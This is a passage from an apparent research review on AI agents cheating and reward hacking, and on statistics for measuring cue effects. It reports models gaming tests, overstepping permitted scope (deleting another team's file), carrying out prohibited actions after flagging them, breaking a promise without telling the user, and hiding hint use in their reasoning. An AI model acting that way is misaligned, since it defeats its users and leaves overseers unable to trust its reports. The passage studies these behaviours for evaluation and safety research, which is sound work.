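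More recent tests with clearer rules found the same behavior. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a run in its cybersecurity tests as cheating if the model goes beyond the permitted scope or takes a prohibited action. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested cheated and that, when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

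Training on cases where the shortcut and the intended solution conflict can correct a misleading association, but it may not help with an agent that already recognizes a method as invalid but uses it anyway.

Researchers can also test whether agents will take a shortcut by showing them one that a teammate has used. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Some experiments used counterfactual pairs that differed only in the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but most also copied one labeled "rejected". The influence carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared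 with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

### Cheating rates in newer models

The models in BAITBENCH were several releases behind by December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

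These rates can't be used to measure how much models have improved since BAITBENCH, because the two tests count different behaviors. Gray Swan's definition includes tampering with a scoring program, but also overstepping a boundary to finish a task. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. That agent may have been careless about other people's work without exploiting any score.

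An average over scenarios can also hide where a model cheats. A model that cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 would have a rate of 8%, the same as one that cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. A developer could identify and avoid the two situations where the first model cheats, but would have to expect the second to cheat occasionally in any situation.

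## Testing whether a model serves its grader or its user

An agent that never cheats in a test may be doing what its user wants, or it may expect the grader to penalize cheating. The grader is whatever scores a model's outputs, such as a set of unit tests or another language model. Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its actions on what it believes the grader rewards. For a reward-seeking model, the misleading cue is its belief about what will score well.

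*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, developed at Apollo Research and OpenAI, of whether a model serves its grader or its user. The paper distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, because a model might skip difficult unit tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeker might never cheat if it expects honest work to score best.

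### Why accurate grading hides the difference

Suppose a user wants a function that sorts names, and the grader rewards functions that sort names correctly. A model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader will both write a correct function. More tasks like this one are confounded in the same way, so they won't distinguish the two models. The models behave differently only when they believe the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

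*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes one such conflict. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't make clear whether it is serving its grader or its user. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief, or mention the grader and then do what the user wants. Monitoring a model's internal activations has a similar limit. In Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

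### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

The simplest test would be to tell the model that its grader prefers one coding style and its user another, then swap the two preferences and see whether the model's style changes. But the model may not believe the claim, especially if it is an odd one, such as that a company's leadership has a strict policy on quotation marks. It may also recognize the prompt as a test. In one case, a model chose the users' style because it expected graders to reward siding with users. A reward-seeker that reasons this way would choose the same style as a model that serves its users, so the test would not distinguish them.

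Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader's or its user's style preferences. The test worked when they explicitly told a model whom to serve: its style followed that party's preference. Without such an instruction, both an early and a late o3 checkpoint (versions saved during training) leaned toward the grader. When the preferences were in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons, but adding a single line that named the task "subtle_bug" changed these figures to −9 and −5.

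The late o3 checkpoint also didn't consistently favor the grader more than the early one did. The researchers treat this as a failure of the test because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training. That argument is partly circular, since the result could also mean reward-seeking hadn't grown. The late checkpoint was generally worse at following instructions, which could also have made it respond less to the stated preferences. The sensitivity to one line of text is a better reason to distrust the method.

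### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, the researchers changed the model's beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning. This means training a model on generated documents, such as articles and memos, that treat some claim as true. Their contrastive version compares two copies of a model trained on opposite claims:

1. They write descriptions of fictional worlds in which an authority prefers one of two coding styles. The authorities are the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. One pair of styles is list comprehensions, which build a list in a single Python expression, and for-loops, which add items one at a time.
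2. A language model extracts facts from each description and expands them into about 4,600 documents.
3. The researchers combine documents about two authorities with opposite preferences. In one set, for example, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In another, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, which contains about 20 million tokens.
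5. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compare the code.

The other two pairs of styles are double versus single quotation marks, and catching errors versus letting the program stop. None of these choices makes the code more correct, so a model that favors one is probably following habit or someone's preference.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never how AI models behave. An earlier experiment by Anthropic used two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that often hacked its rewards and the other a Claude that never did. A model trained on such documents could imitate the Claude they describe, so a change in its behavior wouldn't show that it was acting to please a grader.

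### Why one belief is not enough

A simpler design would teach one copy of the model that the grader prefers comprehensions and the other that it prefers loops, without mentioning anyone else. If the first copy then wrote more comprehensions, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users want them too, since graders usually reward what users want. The researchers call the second possibility belief transfer.

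In one early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and it wrote comprehensions. Across these early experiments, models trained to please different authorities changed their style by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't identify whom a model served.

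Giving another authority the opposite preference removes much of this ambiguity. A model that knows its users prefer loops can't be serving them by writing comprehensions. For a coding style $f$, a grader $G$ and another authority $D$, the grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

$R$ is the share of programs that use style $f$. In the first copy of the model, the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. In the second copy, the grader prefers $\neg f$ and the other authority prefers $f$. The table shows the gap for five simple models when $f$ is comprehensions and the other authority is users.

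| What the model follows | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| A habit of writing comprehensions | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| The grader on 70% of tasks, users on 30% | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
| The grader and users equally often | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

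If the documents increase both copies' use of comprehensions equally, the increase cancels out. But a gap of zero could mean either that the model ignores both authorities or that it follows them equally often.

For most comparisons, the researchers use the difference in log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, where $R$ is the fraction of programs with a given style. They don't use percentage points because a style that already appears in 90% of programs can rise by at most 10 points. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the researchers estimate each $R$ as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ is the number of programs with the style and $n$ is the total.

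### The gap during o3's training

The researchers tested four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style pairs, six authority pairs and two directions, and ran the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

On average, the grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoint, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between authorities other than the grader changed much less. This is evidence that the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents claimed.

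The increase varied by task. The table gives, for each evaluation, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
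| Programming exercises with tools | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 evaluations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The other ten evaluations set the programming task within a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report. The researchers added them because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading, so the average gives a lot of weight to situations chosen for that reason. The evidence of an increase is weak in the exercises with tools, which are closer to routine agent work.

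These probabilities also reflect only chance variation among the evaluation runs, not differences that a second fine-tuning might produce, because the researchers fine-tuned one copy per setting. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the share of comprehensions ranged only from 82% to 86%. But any two of these repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation could be larger.

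### Breaking a promise to finish a task

Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this test, an agent needs administrator rights to edit a file, but its supervisor grants them only if the agent promises never to use the editing tool. The agent can keep its promise and report that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and complete the task.

One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise across about 300 runs per condition.

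| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and made the late checkpoint's odds about 68 times as high. A model that was honest for its own reasons would have kept its promise in both conditions, and one that served the leadership would have shown a negative gap. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where the agent could falsify a regulatory report.

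The written reasoning in one late run fits this interpretation. The model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but it expected the grader to run unit tests that would fail if it kept the promise it was about to make. It made the promise, then broke it without telling the user. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

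The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before fine-tuning as the 87% measured afterward, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, perhaps because it had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of which authority the documents said preferred it. The drop shows that the documents changed more than the model's beliefs about the two authorities. This extra effect would not change the gap between the two copies if it were equal in both, but it may not have been.

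### Models with known allegiances

To check whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to serve one authority in tasks where the three disagreed and kept the runs in which it did so. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs to present serving that authority as the model's own goal, and trained the model on the results.

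On the short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three models. For example, the model trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points when the style was comprehensions. But on the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, but training moved it toward users on all four evaluations. The resulting model was also the least thoroughly trained of the three. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time.

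This explanation is plausible, but the failure is in the comparison between grader and user itself. A test biased toward the grader would produce the same result. Such a bias would make it hard to judge whether any single model favors its grader, but it would matter less when measuring a change between two checkpoints, unless the bias grew during training.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack their rewards by changing the unit tests. The table shows the grader gaps for comprehensions, in percentage points, first for the original models and then for the reward hackers.

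| Model | Average against all three authorities | Against users |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 → 86 | 29 → 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 → 15 | 0 → 7 |

Redwood had previously observed that gpt-oss-120b was more prone to reward hacking than Kimi K2.5, and the gaps are consistent with this. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models learned something broader than a single exploit from the training. The comparison between the two models is less reliable because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which Kimi K2.5 is less likely to treat as its own.

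### Remembering only the grader

The strongest competing explanation for the o3 results is that the models recalled what the grader prefers but not what users prefer. In the researchers' own analysis of what the models wrote, later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often, and almost all of these mentions concerned the grader. A model that remembers that the grader prefers comprehensions, but not that users prefer loops, could write comprehensions because it assumes users want them too, not because it chose the grader over its users. The opposing preference was supposed to rule out this belief transfer.

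The researchers reply that every checkpoint could recall the preferences well when asked directly. They also repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The probability that the average grader gap had grown was still at least 0.997 for all three pairings. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of the ten added evaluations. It also kept runs that recalled only the grader's preference, so it doesn't fully resolve the objection.

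Thinking mostly about the grader could be a sign of reward-seeking, since models with known allegiances each recalled their own authority's preferences best. But models may also remember graders more easily while programming because graders are closely associated with code. The researchers suggest setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with code, but they haven't run this test.

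### What else the fine-tuning changes

In the models with known allegiances, the documents weakened the tendency that the test was meant to measure. Before reading the documents, these models acted for their own authority in 67% to 72% of a separate set of test cases. Afterward, they did so in only 37% to 46%, although they still favored that authority over the others. This gives reason to doubt the method's assumption that the documents change little besides a model's beliefs about the authorities.

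A model can also profess a belief that has little effect on how it develops later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view when asked directly, when challenged and in related tasks. The researchers then trained it on programming problems with incorrect tests, which it learned to pass by cheating.

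Learning to cheat still made the model broadly misaligned, which the belief was meant to prevent. For example, it became more willing to frame a colleague. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Stating in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehavior. The documents also caused some misalignment on one test before the model had learned to cheat.

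Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between cheating and bad behavior. When the researchers instead used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, later training followed it as intended. The problem is therefore more likely to affect the honesty experiment than the coding-style experiments. A model is unlikely to have firm beliefs about which quotation marks OpenAI's leadership prefers, but it may already have reason to doubt the set of documents that described leadership as putting finished tasks ahead of honesty.

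A model could also detect that the documents are fictional. The researchers searched about 80,000 runs for signs of this and found one in which a model wrote that the information might be a red herring. They could find only doubts that a model wrote down, and they are unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models.

### How far the o3 result extends

The failed replication in Olmo 3 is the main evidence from outside the original research group. vigji, who released the code and results, chose this model because its developers had published versions from before and after the same general kind of reinforcement learning. The result may mean that Olmo 3's training didn't make it seek reward. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could reflect a poor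 setup. Training a version of Olmo 3 to please its grader and checking whether the test detects this would help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family. The checkpoints were never released as products, and safety training could have changed whose preferences they followed. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, and models recalled the documents less reliably in some of the more complex tasks. In a long agent task, a small grader gap could therefore mean that the model had failed to recall the grader's stated preferences.

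## Measuring the effect and ruling out other explanations

Suppose a tester takes 200 tasks that need no web search and runs an agent on each twice, once with the [REF] tag and once without. The agent searches on 62 tasks with the tag and on 14 without it. The tester then has to work out how precise this difference is and whether anything besides a learned shortcut could explain it.

### Analyzing 200 pairs

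The totals of 62 and 14 leave out how the agent behaved on each task, which the full table shows.

| | Searches without the tag | No search without the tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with the tag | 10 | 52 | 62 |
| No search with the tag | 4 | 134 | 138 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

In 144 pairs, the agent did the same thing both times. The evidence comes from the other 56, which split 52 to 4. With $b = 52$, $c = 4$ and $n = 200$, the cue effect is

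$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{48}{200} = 24 \text{ points},$$

and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{56-11.52}}{200} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 17.5 to 30.5 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a slightly wider interval, from 16.7 to 31.3. Pairing narrows the interval more when some tasks lead the agent to search whether or not the tag is present, because comparing each task with itself removes the differences between tasks.

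McNemar's test checks whether the 52-to-4 split could be chance. If the tag had no effect, a pair that differed would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{48^2}{56} \approx 41.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 41 less than once in a billion.

### Repeated runs, related tasks and training seeds

Some pairs differ by luck, probably including the four in which the agent searched only without the tag. Running each version several times reduces this noise, but ten runs of 200 tasks are not 2,000 independent observations. If $k$ is the number of runs per version, the variance of the estimated effect is

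$$\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/k}{n}.$$

Here $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is how much the true effect varies from task to task, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the chance variation in a single pair of runs. In the example, the two add up to about 0.22. If each contributes half, ten runs per version lower the standard error from 3.3 points to 2.5, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 2.4. Adding tasks would lower it more than adding runs. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model scores, warns that treating repeated runs as independent makes the standard error too small.

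Tasks can also be related to one another. Suppose the 200 tasks come from 20 templates, each filled in with ten sets of names and numbers. An agent that reacts to the tag on one of the ten will probably react on the others too. With $m$ tasks per template and a correlation of $\rho$ between their effects, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, this factor is 1.9 and the interval widens to about 11 to 37 points, as if the tester had only 54 independent tasks.

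A tester who doesn't know the correlation can use a cluster bootstrap, which involves drawing 20 templates at random with repeats allowed, keeping all the tasks from each one, and recalculating the effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

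All these calculations describe one trained agent. To learn whether the training would produce the shortcut again, a developer has to repeat it with different random seeds and count each trained agent as one observation. Mishra and colleagues used three seeds in the always-A experiment. For Llama 3.1-8B, the share of answers that contradicted correct reasoning averaged 15.6% by the numeric check, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points between seeds. With only three runs, that variation gives a margin of error of about 28 points, so the true average could be close to zero. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose results varied less between seeds, the interval is roughly 17% to 41%.

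### How many pairs a small effect needs

Let $d$ be the share of pairs in which the agent acts differently and $\delta$ the true cue effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold, a tester needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

independent pairs. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of pairs if $d$ stays the same.

| True cue effect | Pairs needed if 10% differ | Pairs needed if 28% differ |
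|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 220 |
| 5 points | 310 | 880 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 5,500 |

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that a test with 200 pairs would probably have missed. Its system uses one language model to suggest attributes that might influence another model's decisions, then edits each attribute and applies McNemar's test to the paired decisions. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said they belonged to a minority religion. The published p-value implies that about 355 decisions changed, roughly 224 in favor of these applicants and 131 against. At the same rates, 200 pairs would give a McNemar statistic of 1.9, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

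Testing many cues also raises the risk of false alarms. If a tester tries 20 cues that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of attributes they tested, which keeps the overall risk at 5%.

A result that misses the threshold doesn't show that the agent ignores the cue. For example, if six of 200 pairs differ in each direction, the estimated effect is zero, but the interval runs from −3.4 to 3.4 points. To conclude that an effect is negligible, the tester should decide in advance how large an effect would matter and check that the whole interval lies within that limit.

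### Other explanations and their controls

Even a precise effect can have a cause other than a shortcut. Each of the main alternatives has its own control.

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The edited task is harder | Have people do both versions, or make an equally difficult edit without the cue |
| The edit is unnatural | Insert an equally odd piece of text that never accompanied the action in training |
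| The agent reasonably took the cue as information | Tell the agent that the cue means nothing, or ask people how they would interpret it |
| The result is noise | Compare two sets of runs on identical tasks |

In the [REF] example, the tester could add a meaningless tag such as [QXF] to the same 200 tasks. If [QXF] raised searches by 20 points, most of the 24-point effect would come from having any strange tag. If it raised them by 2 points, the strangeness of the tag would explain very little of the effect.

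Unnatural edits are easy to create by accident. In one loan application, the editing program gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. This combination is possible but unusual, and a model might react to the mismatch instead of the religion. Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model to remove edits that changed more than the intended attribute, though some odd cases remained.

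The third explanation, that the agent sensibly reads [REF] as a request to find a reference, requires more judgment. If the effect fell from 24 points to 3 after the tester explained that the tag was left over from a filing system, the agent could evidently ignore it when told to. The developer would still have a problem if real tasks contained the tag without an explanation.

To check for noise, the tester can run the untagged tasks twice and analyze the results as if one set had the tag. The true effect is then zero, so an apparent effect would reveal a fault in the procedure, such as a change in the search tool between the two sets of runs.

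### The dispute over altered math problems

A dispute about grade-school math involved all of these explanations. GSM8K is a public set of math problems that many models may have seen in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates, generated 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 87.0% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions, and Phi-3.5-mini's fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's hardly changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers suggested that models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

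Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that most of the drops could be noise. An accuracy of 87% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 7 points. In their tests, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because the original results table may contain copying errors. It gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B identical scores on the new problems, down to the standard deviation, and does the same for the two versions of Llama3-8B.

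Ivanova and colleagues had only each model's overall scores, so they couldn't compare a problem with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and made that comparison, treating each template as a cluster. They found a significant drop in eight of the 20 models, more than the earlier critique found. With a separate test for each model at the 5% threshold, about one false alarm is likely.

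The new problems also contained larger numbers, which made them harder. One original problem had a total of 62 toys, but its template generated totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting that template's three sums right, from 86.6% to 82.1%. That decrease is close to the model's overall drop, but it covers only one template. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, four of the eight drops were no longer statistically significant.

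Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes explain little of the drop in accuracy. In its written solutions, Gemma2-9B got 98.9% of the calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. For a solution with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by only about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8. Larger numbers seem to matter for some models but not others.

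The two sides also disagree about what a correct answer shows. The critics treat each answer as partly a matter of chance, as it would be for a person who sometimes forgets to carry a digit. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a model that understands a grade-school problem should solve it every time, whatever names it contains. They accept that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions. The models were inconsistent, but unreliable reasoning would also produce that result, so it doesn't establish that they were matching patterns.

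To look for causes, Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculations, which suggests that weak arithmetic caused the drop. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the drop appeared only with the original format, and larger numbers explained little or none of it. The researchers found no explanation other than learned patterns for the drop in these two models.

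### Adding a clause that doesn't matter

In a second experiment in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that looked relevant but didn't affect the answers. This produced much larger drops in accuracy, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant in every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the whole set, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, down from 94.9% without the added clauses, and o1-preview scored 77.4%, down from 92.7%.

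Noise can't explain drops this large, but the models may have treated the added clause as a meaningful part of the problem. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the original problems with added clauses, so Opus wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Across all 945, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the new clauses as truly irrelevant. On those problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, indistinguishable from zero.

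This is good evidence that ambiguous wording caused much of the drop in the new set, but it doesn't show that the drop was reasonable in every case. A language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have kept those that are easiest for language models to dismiss. A second model, Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, though accuracy didn't fall significantly on its selection either. Some of the original mistakes are also hard to defend. For example, one problem asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, but o1-preview calculated last year's total.

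Having people solve the problems would show which clauses mislead a careful reader. Ivanova and colleagues suggest another control, warning the model that some information may be irrelevant. If the warning restored its accuracy, the model could do the math but had misjudged what it was being asked to do. For current models, the rerun gives little reason to think that clearly irrelevant clauses still cause large drops in accuracy on grade-school math.

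### Why the agent's own account can't settle the matter

Checking whether the agent's reasoning mentions the cue would be simpler, but a model can use a cue without mentioning it. Researchers have tested for this by adding a hint to a question, selecting the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and found that models usually didn't disclose using them. They concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal unwanted behavior but can't rule it out.

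The result also depends on which text the tester reads. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Young gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its private reasoning acknowledged the hint but its final answer didn't. The reverse was true in 0.5% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers, but the size of this gap is approximate because it was measured by matching keywords. The paper's two automated methods of judging whether models had been open about the hints gave different overall rates, 69.7% and 82.6%.

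Agents often receive cues from tools rather than from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, put signs of a person's views, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. All 15 models they tested were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when the cue came from a tool. They were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary of it.

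In some of these cases, the model may have had no influence to report, because an answer can match a preference without being influenced by it. Each scenario appeared with both opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the preference half the time. On average, the models' answers matched it 43% to 58% of the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only scenarios where the model had taken no firm position without a cue. But if tool outputs influenced the models less than user messages did, the models would also have had less influence to report. Comparing how often each model took a given side under the two opposing preferences would measure that influence directly.

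In the loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time when a decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair, it treated the same debts as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. However, if the 131 changes against minority applicants were chance, about the same number in their favor probably were too. Religion would then have caused only about 90 of the 355 changes, and perfectly accurate explanations would have cited it in only about a quarter of the 355, which is still more than 12.4%.

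Language models that grade other models' work have the same weakness. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels attributing a response to a person or a language model changed the judges' verdicts, but no justification mentioned a label. Giving judges tools to check the work doesn't fully protect them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that even an offhand, hedged remark could shift the verdicts of judges with such tools. For each changed verdict, it compared the judge's runs with and without the remark, which can show whether the judge investigated differently.

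*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. For example, the hint might lead the model to examine option C first, and its written argument for C might then lead it to choose C. An explanation that left out the hint would be incomplete but not false. A test for shortcuts, however, has to measure the hint's influence, which can be done directly by removing the hint from the prompt.

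### Why benchmarks disagree about repairs

A developer who has found a real shortcut will want to know which repair works, but the answer can depend on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods on several benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Overall, methods that did better on one of these two benchmarks tended to do worse on the other.

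Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no failure to repair.
- Different repair methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives extra weight to examples from small groups. They then compare the probability that each model assigns to the correct labels in the worst group:

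$$K = \log\frac{P_{\text{reweighted}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

A high $K$ means the spurious correlation is a major reason the task is hard. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so a method that does well on Waterbirds may be addressing a kind of spurious correlation that contributes little to the difficulty of NICO++.

The ImageNetBG benchmark failed all three requirements. MultiNLI, the sentence-pair collection behind HANS, failed the third, but that result is less certain because $K$ depends on the model used to calculate it, and MultiNLI required a text model while most of the others used an image model. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement between benchmarks. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, a different method came first on Waterbirds.

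They recommend choosing a repair that works on the benchmark with the closest $K$. In their tests, this matched or beat both averaging over all benchmarks and averaging over only the valid ones on five of eight datasets. Some of the gains were under one point, and on one dataset it did 7.7 points worse than the best alternative.

These experiments used image and text classifiers, but the requirements also make sense for agents. A test of a repair needs an ordinarily trained agent that has the shortcut. In the tool-use experiment, most code tags had little effect, so almost any repair would have seemed to work on them. Averaging over different shortcuts can hide a repair's weakness. Robot policies trained with LangForce did better when the request changed than when the object moved, and a developer whose robot will encounter moved objects needs the second result. The most relevant test uses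 the kind of cue the developer expects in use and puts it in the part of the agent's input where the developer expects it.

### Artificial cues and failures in real use

Artificial cues make clean experiments possible, but an agent may never encounter a tag like [REF] in its work. It may also recognize an artificial task as a test. The evidence on whether results carry over to real use is mostly indirect.

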